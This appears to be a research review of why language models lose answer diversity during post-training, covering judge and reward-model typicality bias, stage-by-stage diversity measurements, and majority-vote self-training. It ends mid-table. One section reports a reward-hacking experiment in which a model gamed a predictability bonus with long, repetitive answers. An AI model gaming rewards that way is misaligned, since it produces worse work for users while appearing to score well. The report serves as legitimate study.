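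Researchers have directly tested whether AI judges prefer predictable answers. In the main Chatbot Arena comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, four of the six open models had a stronger preference than human voters for low-perplexity answers, meaning answers the model itself could predict well. One of the other two, StableLM, showed no clear preference for them. In a follow-up, all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models had a stronger preference than people did.

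The study began as an attempt to explain why judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred another model's. Most of the open judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as one of their own that was equally predictable, as measured by perplexity. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so this explanation remains untested for the judge with the largest bias.

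Comparing judges with people partly controls for quality, because people should also prefer predictable answers if those answers are better. However, human votes may be noisier than a judge's. Suppose careful raters would choose the more predictable answer 70% of the time on its merits. If a third of human votes are random, people will choose it only 63% of the time, and a judge that always applied the careful raters' standard would wrongly appear biased toward predictable answers. To separate self-preference from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. Researchers could make the same comparison for predictable answers, whoever wrote them.

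Predictability explains only part of a judge's behaviour. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge's choices between answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, three of the four judges ranked artificially predictable text last, so judges' preference for predictability has limits.

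### Answers that people rate equally

A scorer's own preferences matter most when people consider the answers equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with perplexities from 56 language models. All three kinds of score agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

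Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally, so training may favour one of them for no good reason. That may well be true, but lower correlations with human ratings among answers of similar quality are weak evidence for it. Selecting such answers reduces the differences that a score is supposed to detect, but not its errors. For example, if a score has a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, halving the spread of the ratings lowers the correlation to 0.35 even though the score is no less accurate.

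The correlations also don't show which of two equally rated answers gets the higher reward, because errors in favour of unusual answers would lower agreement as much as errors in favour of typical ones. The study has human ratings, rewards and perplexities for the same answers, so a researcher could test this directly by taking pairs with nearly equal human ratings and checking whether the more predictable answer usually has the higher reward.

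The paper is better known for its claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers, and that each model repeats itself when asked the same thing again. For 79% of combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this threshold is too easy to reach. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas also exceeded it. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues don't discuss the rating experiment.

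Not all reward models penalise originality. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examined reward models trained to prefer experts' edits of AI-written passages over the originals. Passages with higher rewards contained more expressions that people judged creative, with an odds ratio of 1.30. This suggests that the choice of preference data can make a reward model favour creative writing, despite any biases it inherits from its base model.

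### What training does with a biased score

An experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows what can happen when a score explicitly rewards typicality. An automatic check rewarded answers for following instructions, and those that earned a positive reward also received a bonus of

α exp(ℓ),

where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model. During training, ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means that the typical probability of a token rose from 22% to 51%. The rating for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became very repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%.

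Repetition raises the per-token average because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just seen. The result shows that a bonus based on this average can damage long answers, even though it barely changes γ for them. It doesn't show that ordinary reward models contain such a bonus, because the designers added this one deliberately.

In one case, an image generator's bias came from a learned reward. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX on scores from HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences that tends to overrate smooth, glossy images. They call the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse". When they used Flow-GRPO, a common training method, the reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of how many artistic styles the generator covered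 fell from 0.179 to 0.044. The test prompts named specific styles, so the generator was also failing to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues corrected the reward by changing how it represents the prompt. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's. Adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, so they learned a general shift in the prompt's embedding that had a similar effect. Training on the corrected reward gave a style coverage of 0.253, higher than before any preference training.

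The improvement is good evidence that the reward's bias caused much of the collapse. But a preference for glossiness isn't necessarily a preference for images that FLUX already tended to produce, and optimisation can magnify either preference.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

Completely removing a reward model's preference for typical outputs would only lower γ to 1, its value under an ordinary KL penalty. Researchers have mostly tried to remove simpler biases.

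Fein and colleagues do so by editing a reward model's internal activations. For length, they average the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers, and take the difference as a direction p of length one. They then remove that direction from each activation vector h:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

On school mathematics problems, the AllenAI reward model scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. The edit raised the rate for verbose correct answers to 75% and left the rate for concise ones almost unchanged. Fein and colleagues attribute the original gap to overcorrection in earlier efforts to remove a preference for long answers.

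They consider the preference for particular models' styles too entangled with content for this method, but their evidence is mixed. Removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's ability to detect style almost to chance in four of the five reward models. By their own criterion, that suggests a fairly simple bias, although the reward may still respond to style that the classifier can't detect.

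*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) targets several biases at once. The method identifies neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and replaces their activations with median values. For one reward model, FsfairX, an existing length correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer was plainer, but lowered it from 88% to 60% where the better answer was more elaborately formatted. The neuron edit changed both figures by at most one point, so it avoided the drop in accuracy but didn't fix the bias on that test. These corrections target visible features of style, and neither paper tests whether they make a trained model's answers more varied.

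Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model, with and without the penalty. The penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. One likely reason is that expressing uncertainty takes words, so the penalty discourages it.

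A simplified calculation shows how the pressure moves. Suppose the features of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward gives each feature i a weight g_i. Under a KL penalty, training shifts the average of feature j by Σ_ji g_i/β, summed over all features i. Removing the weight on feature i therefore changes the average of feature j by

−Σ_ji g_i/β.

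For example, suppose β is 0.1, and length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.3. Removing a weight of 0.1 on length then raises average confidence by 0.3, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss problems the correction introduces, because they appear only in the answers that training produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can score identically on such a test, even if the tester knows the true reward. None of the 30 published works on mitigation they surveyed reports enough evidence to rule out these failures.

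The same risk applies to typicality. Coherent text tends to be predictable, so subtracting a reward for predictability could also remove part of the reward for coherence. A developer would need to train a model on the corrected reward and measure the model's coherence, length, confidence and accuracy as well as its diversity.

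## How much of the lost diversity in language models does the preference explain?

If raters' preference for typical answers causes mode collapse, most of the variety should disappear during preference training, since that is when developers use raters' choices. The surviving answers should be ones the base model already favoured. Equally good answers should keep their order of popularity while the gaps between them grow, because the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1. These predictions can be tested because some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, of their model from each stage of training.

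### Where the variety disappears

Zhang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1, by having it continue poems after each stage of training. Their diversity score, based on embedding distance, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the fall therefore came before the developers used any preference data. The proportional losses were closer, with SFT removing 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO removing 48% of what was left.

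Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured diversity by embedding distance.

The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning, ending with 38%. The Instruct version lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% in reinforcement learning, ending with 34%. Six other models, the RL-Zero models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% on average.

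Instruct's SFT figure is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because its training started from the Think checkpoint. The first round had already removed 62% of the diversity. The second used examples from a wider range of sources and restored 24 points, so SFT can add diversity as well as remove it.

In other models, the loss is spread differently across the training stages. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw at random from stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split. They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the stated distribution. For OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, the error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

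*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO rather than SFT. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, the average entropy per token fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. Liu also measured the share of factual questions for which all of a model's sampled answers fell into one group of similar answers. This share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO, but only 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after all its training. Because a question counts only if all its answers are similar, a model could lose much of its diversity at SFT without raising this share.

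The table gives each stage's share of the total change, calculated from these figures.

| Model | Measure | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | Variety of poems | 71% | 29% | not included |
| Olmo 3 Think | Variety on 15 tasks | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety on 15 tasks | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 | Error in random draws | 41% | 44% | 15% |
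| Zephyr | Entropy per token | 30% | 70% | no such stage |

Preference training accounts for most of the lost variety only in Zephyr. But each stage's share of the loss partly depends on the order of the stages. Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same variety, about 1.8 effective answers per prompt compared with 3.4 for the base model. DPO removed little variety from Think, which had little left by then, and 37% of the variety Instruct still had. If developers could apply DPO before SFT, it might remove much of the variety that SFT now removes.

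Olmo 3's preference data are also weak evidence about human taste. Most of the pairs come from Delta Learning, which labels a stronger model's answer as preferred over a weaker model's. The Instruct version adds pairs judged by GPT models. A human preference for familiar text could affect these data only indirectly.

### Wrong answers and better stories

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57–64% of the loss on mathematics, and 38% of the loss on a set of short programming problems called MBPP, to correct answers becoming less varied. Greater accuracy alone can therefore explain roughly two fifths of the loss on mathematics.

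The remaining narrowing has practical consequences for majority voting, in which a model answers a problem 16 times and submits its most common answer. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Much of that gap is because Think already solved 93% of the problems in one attempt. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

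Comparing the variety of a model's stories with the base model's can mislead. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Many of the base model's stories were evidently worse than those that replaced them, so their disappearance isn't mode collapse in the strict sense. Working out how much of the 63% was a real loss would require a group of equally good stories.

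### Do the base model's favourites survive?

When a model is asked for a random number between 1 and 30, the possible replies are close to perfectly tied in usefulness, since no number is a better answer than another. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each number directly from the models' token probabilities, which avoids sampling error. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's choices were more concentrated.

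If the tuned model's distribution were a power of the base model's, both models would produce the same number most often. That happened in only three of the 15 pairs. Even those three matches could be coincidence, because a few numbers are common across many models. Pairing the tuned models with the base models at random would give 3.5 matches on average.

Some of the reversals are extreme. Qwen3-1.7B's base model chose 17 most often, 18% of the time. The tuned version chose 15 99.3% of the time and 17 about once in 3,000 requests. The base version of Gemma 3 4B chose 17 slightly less often than if all the numbers were equally likely, and the tuned version chose it 99.96% of the time.

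The comparison has a weakness, because the base models received two worked examples while the tuned models received a chat request with "Answer" already filled in. Several base models also spread their choices almost evenly, so a small change of prompt could change their top choice. Still, sharpening alone can't turn a near-even spread that slightly favours one number into near-certainty about another.

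Ansari also reports that tuned models avoid round numbers but base models don't. This is weaker evidence of a new preference than it appears, because when one or two numbers have nearly all the probability, almost any small group of numbers will have a low share. In 13 of the 15 tuned models, the most common number is 14, 15 or 17, which is more suggestive. Raters, or whoever wrote the example answers, may consider such numbers better replies because they look more random. If so, the numbers didn't all have the same reward.

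There is also a theoretical reason why the final model might not preserve the base model's order. Developers usually hold a model close to its SFT checkpoint during preference training, whereas the typicality preference concerns what is common in ordinary writing, which the base model measures better. With both models in the formula, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

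If SFT reverses the order of two tied answers, the typicality term may not be strong enough to reverse it again. The formula does make a sharper prediction about what happens between the two checkpoints. For tied answers,

log [π*(y)/π_SFT(y)] = (α/β) · log π_base(y) + a constant.

Answers that the base model favoured should therefore gain the most during preference training, whatever SFT did beforehand. Ansari compared base models with finished ones, so those results can't test this prediction.

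Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) come closer to an answer in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* because they examined each training stage separately. They tested Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 on fifteen tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a random prime, each with 100 differently worded openings to the reply. The base models' choices depended heavily on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, all 100 wordings produced nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one of the 100 distributions from the base model.

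DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability on that distribution's main peaks, as sharpening would. The peaks' average share was 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tulu 3. However, Samanta and colleagues identified the original distribution by searching 100 candidates for the best match to the SFT model, and the best of 100 will often match fairly well. The total probability on the peaks also doesn't show whether they kept their order. Slight differences in reward would also concentrate probability if the KL penalty was weak.

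An older method could test the power law. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) searches for a single temperature that makes an aligned model's answers to multiple-choice questions match its pretrained version's as closely as possible. If the aligned distribution were an exact power of the pretrained one, the right temperature would remove the difference. However, the method was designed to correct overconfidence, and multiple-choice questions have right answers, so the options aren't tied in usefulness.

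For longer answers, a temperature isn't the right thing to fit. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sampling each token at a low temperature isn't equivalent to raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and renormalizing. For example, suppose a model begins a joke with "Why" 40% of the time and always finishes those jokes the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with "A" and then chooses equally between two endings.

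| | "Why" joke | First "A" joke | Second "A" joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Whole-answer probabilities squared | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Each token at temperature 1/2 | 31% | 35% | 35% |

Squaring the probabilities of whole answers keeps the "Why" joke the most likely, but lowering the token temperature makes it the least likely. Testing the typicality account on jokes or stories therefore requires the probabilities of complete answers.

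Optimising typicality directly is also difficult in practice. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) trained models with the base model's log-probability as the only reward and found the training highly unstable. The smooth power law describes the optimum of such training, which a real run may never reach.

### Narrow training data

If the example answers for SFT come from a narrow source, a model that learns them perfectly will be equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues believe this happened to Think, whose examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's additional examples came from several other models, and its variety partly recovered. The two versions differ in more than the number of sources, so this isn't a controlled test, but the recovery is hard to explain if SFT narrows models regardless of the data.

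Think also writes out its reasoning before answering, which could itself have made the answers more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the model skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task, but the answers were hardly more varied, though stories became slightly more so.

Jang and colleagues found that a model can lose variety after SFT alone. Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version had no RLHF, according to its developers, yet its average error in drawing from stated distributions was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Jang and colleagues also took the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after SFT and added different amounts of it to the base model. The error rose steadily from 0.236 with none of the difference to 0.317 with all of it, and reached 0.410 with 125%. Extra training isn't enough to cause the problem, since a version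 of Qwen2.5 with extended pretraining on code had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

A typicality preference could still contribute to the diversity lost during SFT. Many SFT examples come from models that have been through preference training. If raters' choices made those models' answers less varied, SFT would pass this on to a model that never trained on preference data. These comparisons can't rule this out, because doing so would require knowing why the earlier models' answers were alike.

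SFT on one-sided labels can easily override a base model's inclinations. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including topics missing from the training data. This happened for both sides of all six disagreements, even when the base model leaned the other way, and DPO and RLHF had similar effects. The models kept the answers the labels favoured, whether or not those answers had been typical.

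### Chat templates

A chat template surrounds a user's request with markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five instruction-tuned models' answers with and without their templates. Removing the template increased diversity in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, although the models' weights were the same. On one set of story endings, Llama 3 8B's diversity score rose from 0.20 to 0.38.

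One of the five models, Tulu 3 8B, had been through SFT but no preference training. Across the six tasks that Yun and colleagues scored by embedding distance, removing its template raised diversity by 22% on average, compared with 37% to 71% for the other four. So the template's effect doesn't require preference data, though preference training might strengthen it.

Even plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" reduced variety, so the special markers aren't solely responsible. A likely explanation is that post-training teaches the model to answer narrowly when the template is present, and that without it the model partly returns to the broader range of answers it learned in pretraining. If so, the template controls when the narrowness appears, but something else in training must create it. The extra variety may also include answers that a user wouldn't want, as with the base model's stories.

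### The training objective and hidden-state offsets

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The RL-Zero models offer a test of this claim because they were trained without a KL penalty. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but their accuracy hardly improved. They solved between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Their training may therefore have been too short to show how the objective affects diversity.

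Instruct's results support the argument better. Its reinforcement-learning stage used a reward that depended only on checkable results, and it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on those same problems. Among the RL-Zero models, diversity also depended on the kind of reward. Models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity across the 15 tasks, and those trained on code kept 88%.

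Preference optimisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to what raters like. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to driving situations. The model learned to rank the best response first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but almost everything it wrote became repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

A shift in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token, caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for every prompt and for both good and bad responses. In the runs that Li and colleagues measured, it lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. A ranking loss depends only on this gap, so training did little to stop the shift from growing. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the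 collapse, but adding random shifts of equal size didn't.

The same kind of failure occurred in 14 of 17 base models under this ranking loss. The base models typically gave the winning tokens log-probabilities 17 to 39 nats below those of their most likely tokens, which makes the winning tokens at least 24 million times less likely. A typicality preference would have nearly the opposite effect, because sharpening would make such tokens even rarer. Ordinary DPO also produced a shared shift but no such collapse, even with three times as much training. A developer would notice a model that repeats one token, so this mechanism can explain failed training runs but not why a fluent model keeps telling the same joke.

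### Too much variety, and too little without training

Post-training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, two people's answers match 58% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 90 to 10 match 82% of the time, so the model is less varied than people. With a 60 to 40 split they match 52% of the time, and the model is more varied.

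Their analysis shows why fitting a model to limited data can cause either error. Let p be the human distribution, q the model's distribution after one training run, and b the average error across runs. The expected chance that two answers from the same model coincide is

Σp² + Var(q) + Σb² + 2Σpb,

where Var(q) is the variance of each answer's probability across runs, summed over answers. The second and third terms can only add repetition. The last is negative when the errors move probability from common answers to rare ones, and it can outweigh the other two. In the 60/40 example, with no variation between runs, the sum is 0.58 + 0 + 0.02 − 0.08, or 0.52.

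Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. Before further training, three of them repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. This supports the view that the diversity lost in SFT depends on the training examples. It also means the base model's variety isn't necessarily the right target, since a base model may be more varied than people.

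Some of the lost diversity may come from the task. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models' predictions of people's survey answers varied less than the actual answers, and that the predictions of ordinary supervised models, which had no alignment training, did too. A model given only a few facts about a person tends to predict something close to the average answer.

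Text can also become narrower as a model runs, even though its weights don't change. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The copies kept using new words but soon stopped moving to new subjects. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing different models and rewarding variety, didn't reliably help. A single model that kept reading its own output showed a similar pattern.

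Kong and colleagues suggest that each model reinforces whatever is already common in the conversation. Their experiments don't rule out that raters' preferences also contribute, because the models in the long conversations had all been post-trained. The "uncensored" versions they tried had been altered to refuse fewer requests, which may not remove a preference for familiar text. Running the same conversations with base models would test this better.

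Measurements of deployed models confirm that the narrowness matters to users but give little evidence about its cause. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that collected about 70 million factual claims from 27 models on 155 topics. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave information at least 18.7% less varied than a Google search. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play different people and answer each opinion survey question 50 times as each person. In 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer every time. Springer and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models generally told less varied stories than smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

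### How much weight each cause can bear

Zhang and colleagues accept that SFT and chat templates also reduce variety, and write that the typicality bias "exacerbates the algorithmic causes of mode collapse". That is a reasonable reading of the formula, in which a typicality preference sharpens whatever distribution the earlier stages left. In their abstract, they go further and give the bias a "central role". The HelpSteer estimates support the existence of the preference, and the Tulu results show that DPO reduces variety, but neither shows how much of that reduction the preference caused.

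The preference could be strong enough to matter. In HelpSteer, the difference in average log-probability per token between two replies with equal correctness ratings has a standard deviation of 0.62, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 for single replies. If the values for single replies are normally distributed, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would raise the optimal model's average log-probability per token by 0.57 × 0.44²/0.1, or about 1.1. The average reply would then be more predictable than 99% of replies before training. This estimate extrapolates far beyond most of the text that raters compared, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. More predictable wording also doesn't necessarily mean fewer ideas.

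For Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, SFT is the largest identified source of the loss, and the recovery in Olmo 3 Instruct suggests that the choice of examples is a large part of the reason. A direct effect of raters' preference for typical outputs can explain at most the loss at DPO, which was 29% of the total in Tulu 3 and 35% in Olmo 3 Instruct. The true figure is probably lower, because DPO also magnifies small differences in reward that are unrelated to typicality. The random-number results also suggest a lower figure, since the surviving answers often weren't the base model's most likely ones. In Zephyr, the preference could explain more of the loss, but the evidence there is entropy per token, which doesn't show which answers survived.

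These limits would be too low if narrow teachers passed on their own raters' preference. They could also be too low for models whose developers rely more on human ratings than Olmo 3's did. For most commercial models, outsiders don't have the intermediate checkpoints or the preference data, so they can measure how alike the answers are but can't divide the loss of diversity among its causes.

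## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The rewards considered so far measure typicality with a fixed reference model, so an answer's typicality stays the same throughout training. Some training methods instead use the model being trained. Each update then makes the favoured answers more typical, which raises their reward at the next update.

Suppose a reward includes α log π(y), where π is the current model. The average of log π over the model's own outputs is −H, so this term subtracts α from the entropy weight. With a KL penalty of strength β, the typicality weight is a = β and the entropy weight is b = β − α, which gives

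γ = a/b = β/(β − α).

When α is half of β, γ is 2, compared with 1.5 for an equally strong preference measured by a fixed reference model. When α is 90% of β, γ is 10 instead of 1.9. When α equals β, the entropy terms cancel and the optimum is normally a single answer. When α is greater than β, always giving the same answer is a local optimum, whichever answer it is, so the starting point can determine which answer the model ends up giving.

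### Majority votes and confidence

Developers reward models for agreeing with themselves because this doesn't require known correct answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to a problem and treats the most common final answer as the label. Samples that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method can therefore train a model on the same problems used to test it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

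Confidence rewards score an answer by the model's confidence while generating it, without needing a vote. Confidence can be measured, for example, by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens or by how low the entropy of the model's next-token distributions is.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the formula for the KL optimum to majority voting. If the majority answer has probability p, one full round of training raises it to

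p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% reaches 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The proof uses the current model as the reference in every round. If the reference were fixed at the starting model, the probability would stop at 64%. This difference matters little at β = 0.001, the setting in TTRL, because a single round would multiply the answer's odds by e^1000. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that a majority-vote reward drives the most common answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

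### Two thresholds for a single problem

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong an opposing force must be to prevent this. They consider one problem with n possible answers. An answer's reward is its own probability p_i, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is then S = Σ p_j², the chance that two samples agree. An exploration term of strength c pulls every probability towards 1/n. Under the plain policy gradient, the logits change at the rate

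dz_i/dt = p_i (p_i − S) + c (1/n − p_i).

Without exploration, even the natural policy gradient fails to preserve the ratio between two answers' probabilities, p_i and p_j. The log of this ratio grows at the rate p_i − p_j, so a larger lead grows faster. With a verifiable reward and two correct answers, that rate would be zero.

To find the lower threshold, suppose all n answers start equally likely and one answer's probability rises by a small amount f. To first order, S stays at 1/n, so the reward term is f/n and the exploration term is −cf. The answer's lead grows if c is below 1/n and shrinks if c is above it, so the threshold for ten answers is 0.10.

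The upper threshold concerns collapsed states, in which one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

Since M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, no collapsed state survives if c exceeds n/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.28 for ten answers. For smaller c, the equation usually has two solutions, and only a state with M above one half is stable.

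Between 0.10 and 0.28, the spread-out state and the collapsed states are all stable, so the starting point decides. At c = 0.2, the balance points are 24% and 76%. If the favourite starts above 24% and the other nine answers are equally likely, its share ends up at 76%. If it starts below 24%, all ten answers become equally likely. The same formula gives the strength needed to stop a favourite from taking over:

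| Favourite's starting share | c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

Exploration is therefore most effective early in training. But this form of exploration prevents collapse by making every answer equally likely, which discards whatever the model had learned about the problem.

The thresholds also depend on the exact reward. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward, but 0.36 and 0.77 for a majority vote. In a rough comparison, they note that TTRL's KL coefficient of 0.001 is more than 300 times too small to prevent collapse.

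### Why the initial favourite wins

Below the lower threshold, almost every starting point leads to collapse onto the answer that was initially most likely. Neither the reward nor the exploration term depends on an answer's content, so two equally likely answers always change in the same way and remain equally likely. A less likely answer therefore can't overtake a more likely one, because it would first have to become equally likely, and the two would then stay equal. If a model starts with a wrong answer at 40% and the correct one at 30%, the correct answer can never become the more likely of the two, however strong the exploration.

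Exploration can still keep the correct answer among the samples, where a person or a checking program could find it. Without exploration, the correct answer may vanish, in what *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the extinction window. Overturning a wrong majority requires information about the answers themselves. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, so a verified answer can win the vote over a more common false one.

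The argument is about the average update for one problem in isolation. Sampling noise can change the majority in a small group, and a real model uses the same parameters for many problems.

### Adding a bonus before or after GRPO's normalisation

A bonus for rare answers is another way to encourage exploration. In Hwang and Hwang's version, each sample receives a bonus of −c_b log(share), where share is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. The bonus can be added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

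Suppose a model has nearly collapsed, so that seven of eight samples give the favourite answer and one gives a rare answer. The favourite gets 1 more than the rare answer from the vote, and the rare answer gets c_b (log 8 − log(8/7)), or 1.95c_b, more from the bonus. If the bonus is added before the division, the rare answer has the higher total when c_b is above 0.51, because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is higher.

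If the bonus is added after dividing by the standard deviation, it has to overcome a larger gap. Seven rewards of one and one of zero have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division increases the favourite's lead from 1 to 3.02, and c_b must exceed 1.55. A bonus with c_b = 0.6 is worth 1.17, which is enough to overcome a lead of 1 but not 3.02. The division increases the lead more in larger groups, multiplying it by eight with 64 samples. If the model hasn't yet collapsed, a slightly weaker bonus is enough. With groups of eight and many possible answers, the calculated threshold for c_b is 1.38 when the bonus is added after the division.

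### The MATH-500 experiment

Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority vote on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on about half. Training ran for 200 steps, each using eight answers to each of 16 problems, so each problem came up about 25 times. They then sampled 32 answers per problem. In the table, a problem counts as collapsed if one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples. The table leaves out problems where one answer already dominated at the start. For the last column, a separate model scored 32 new answers and picked the best.

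| Training | Collapsed problems | pass@1 | pass@32 | Majority answer correct | Best of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 60.3% |
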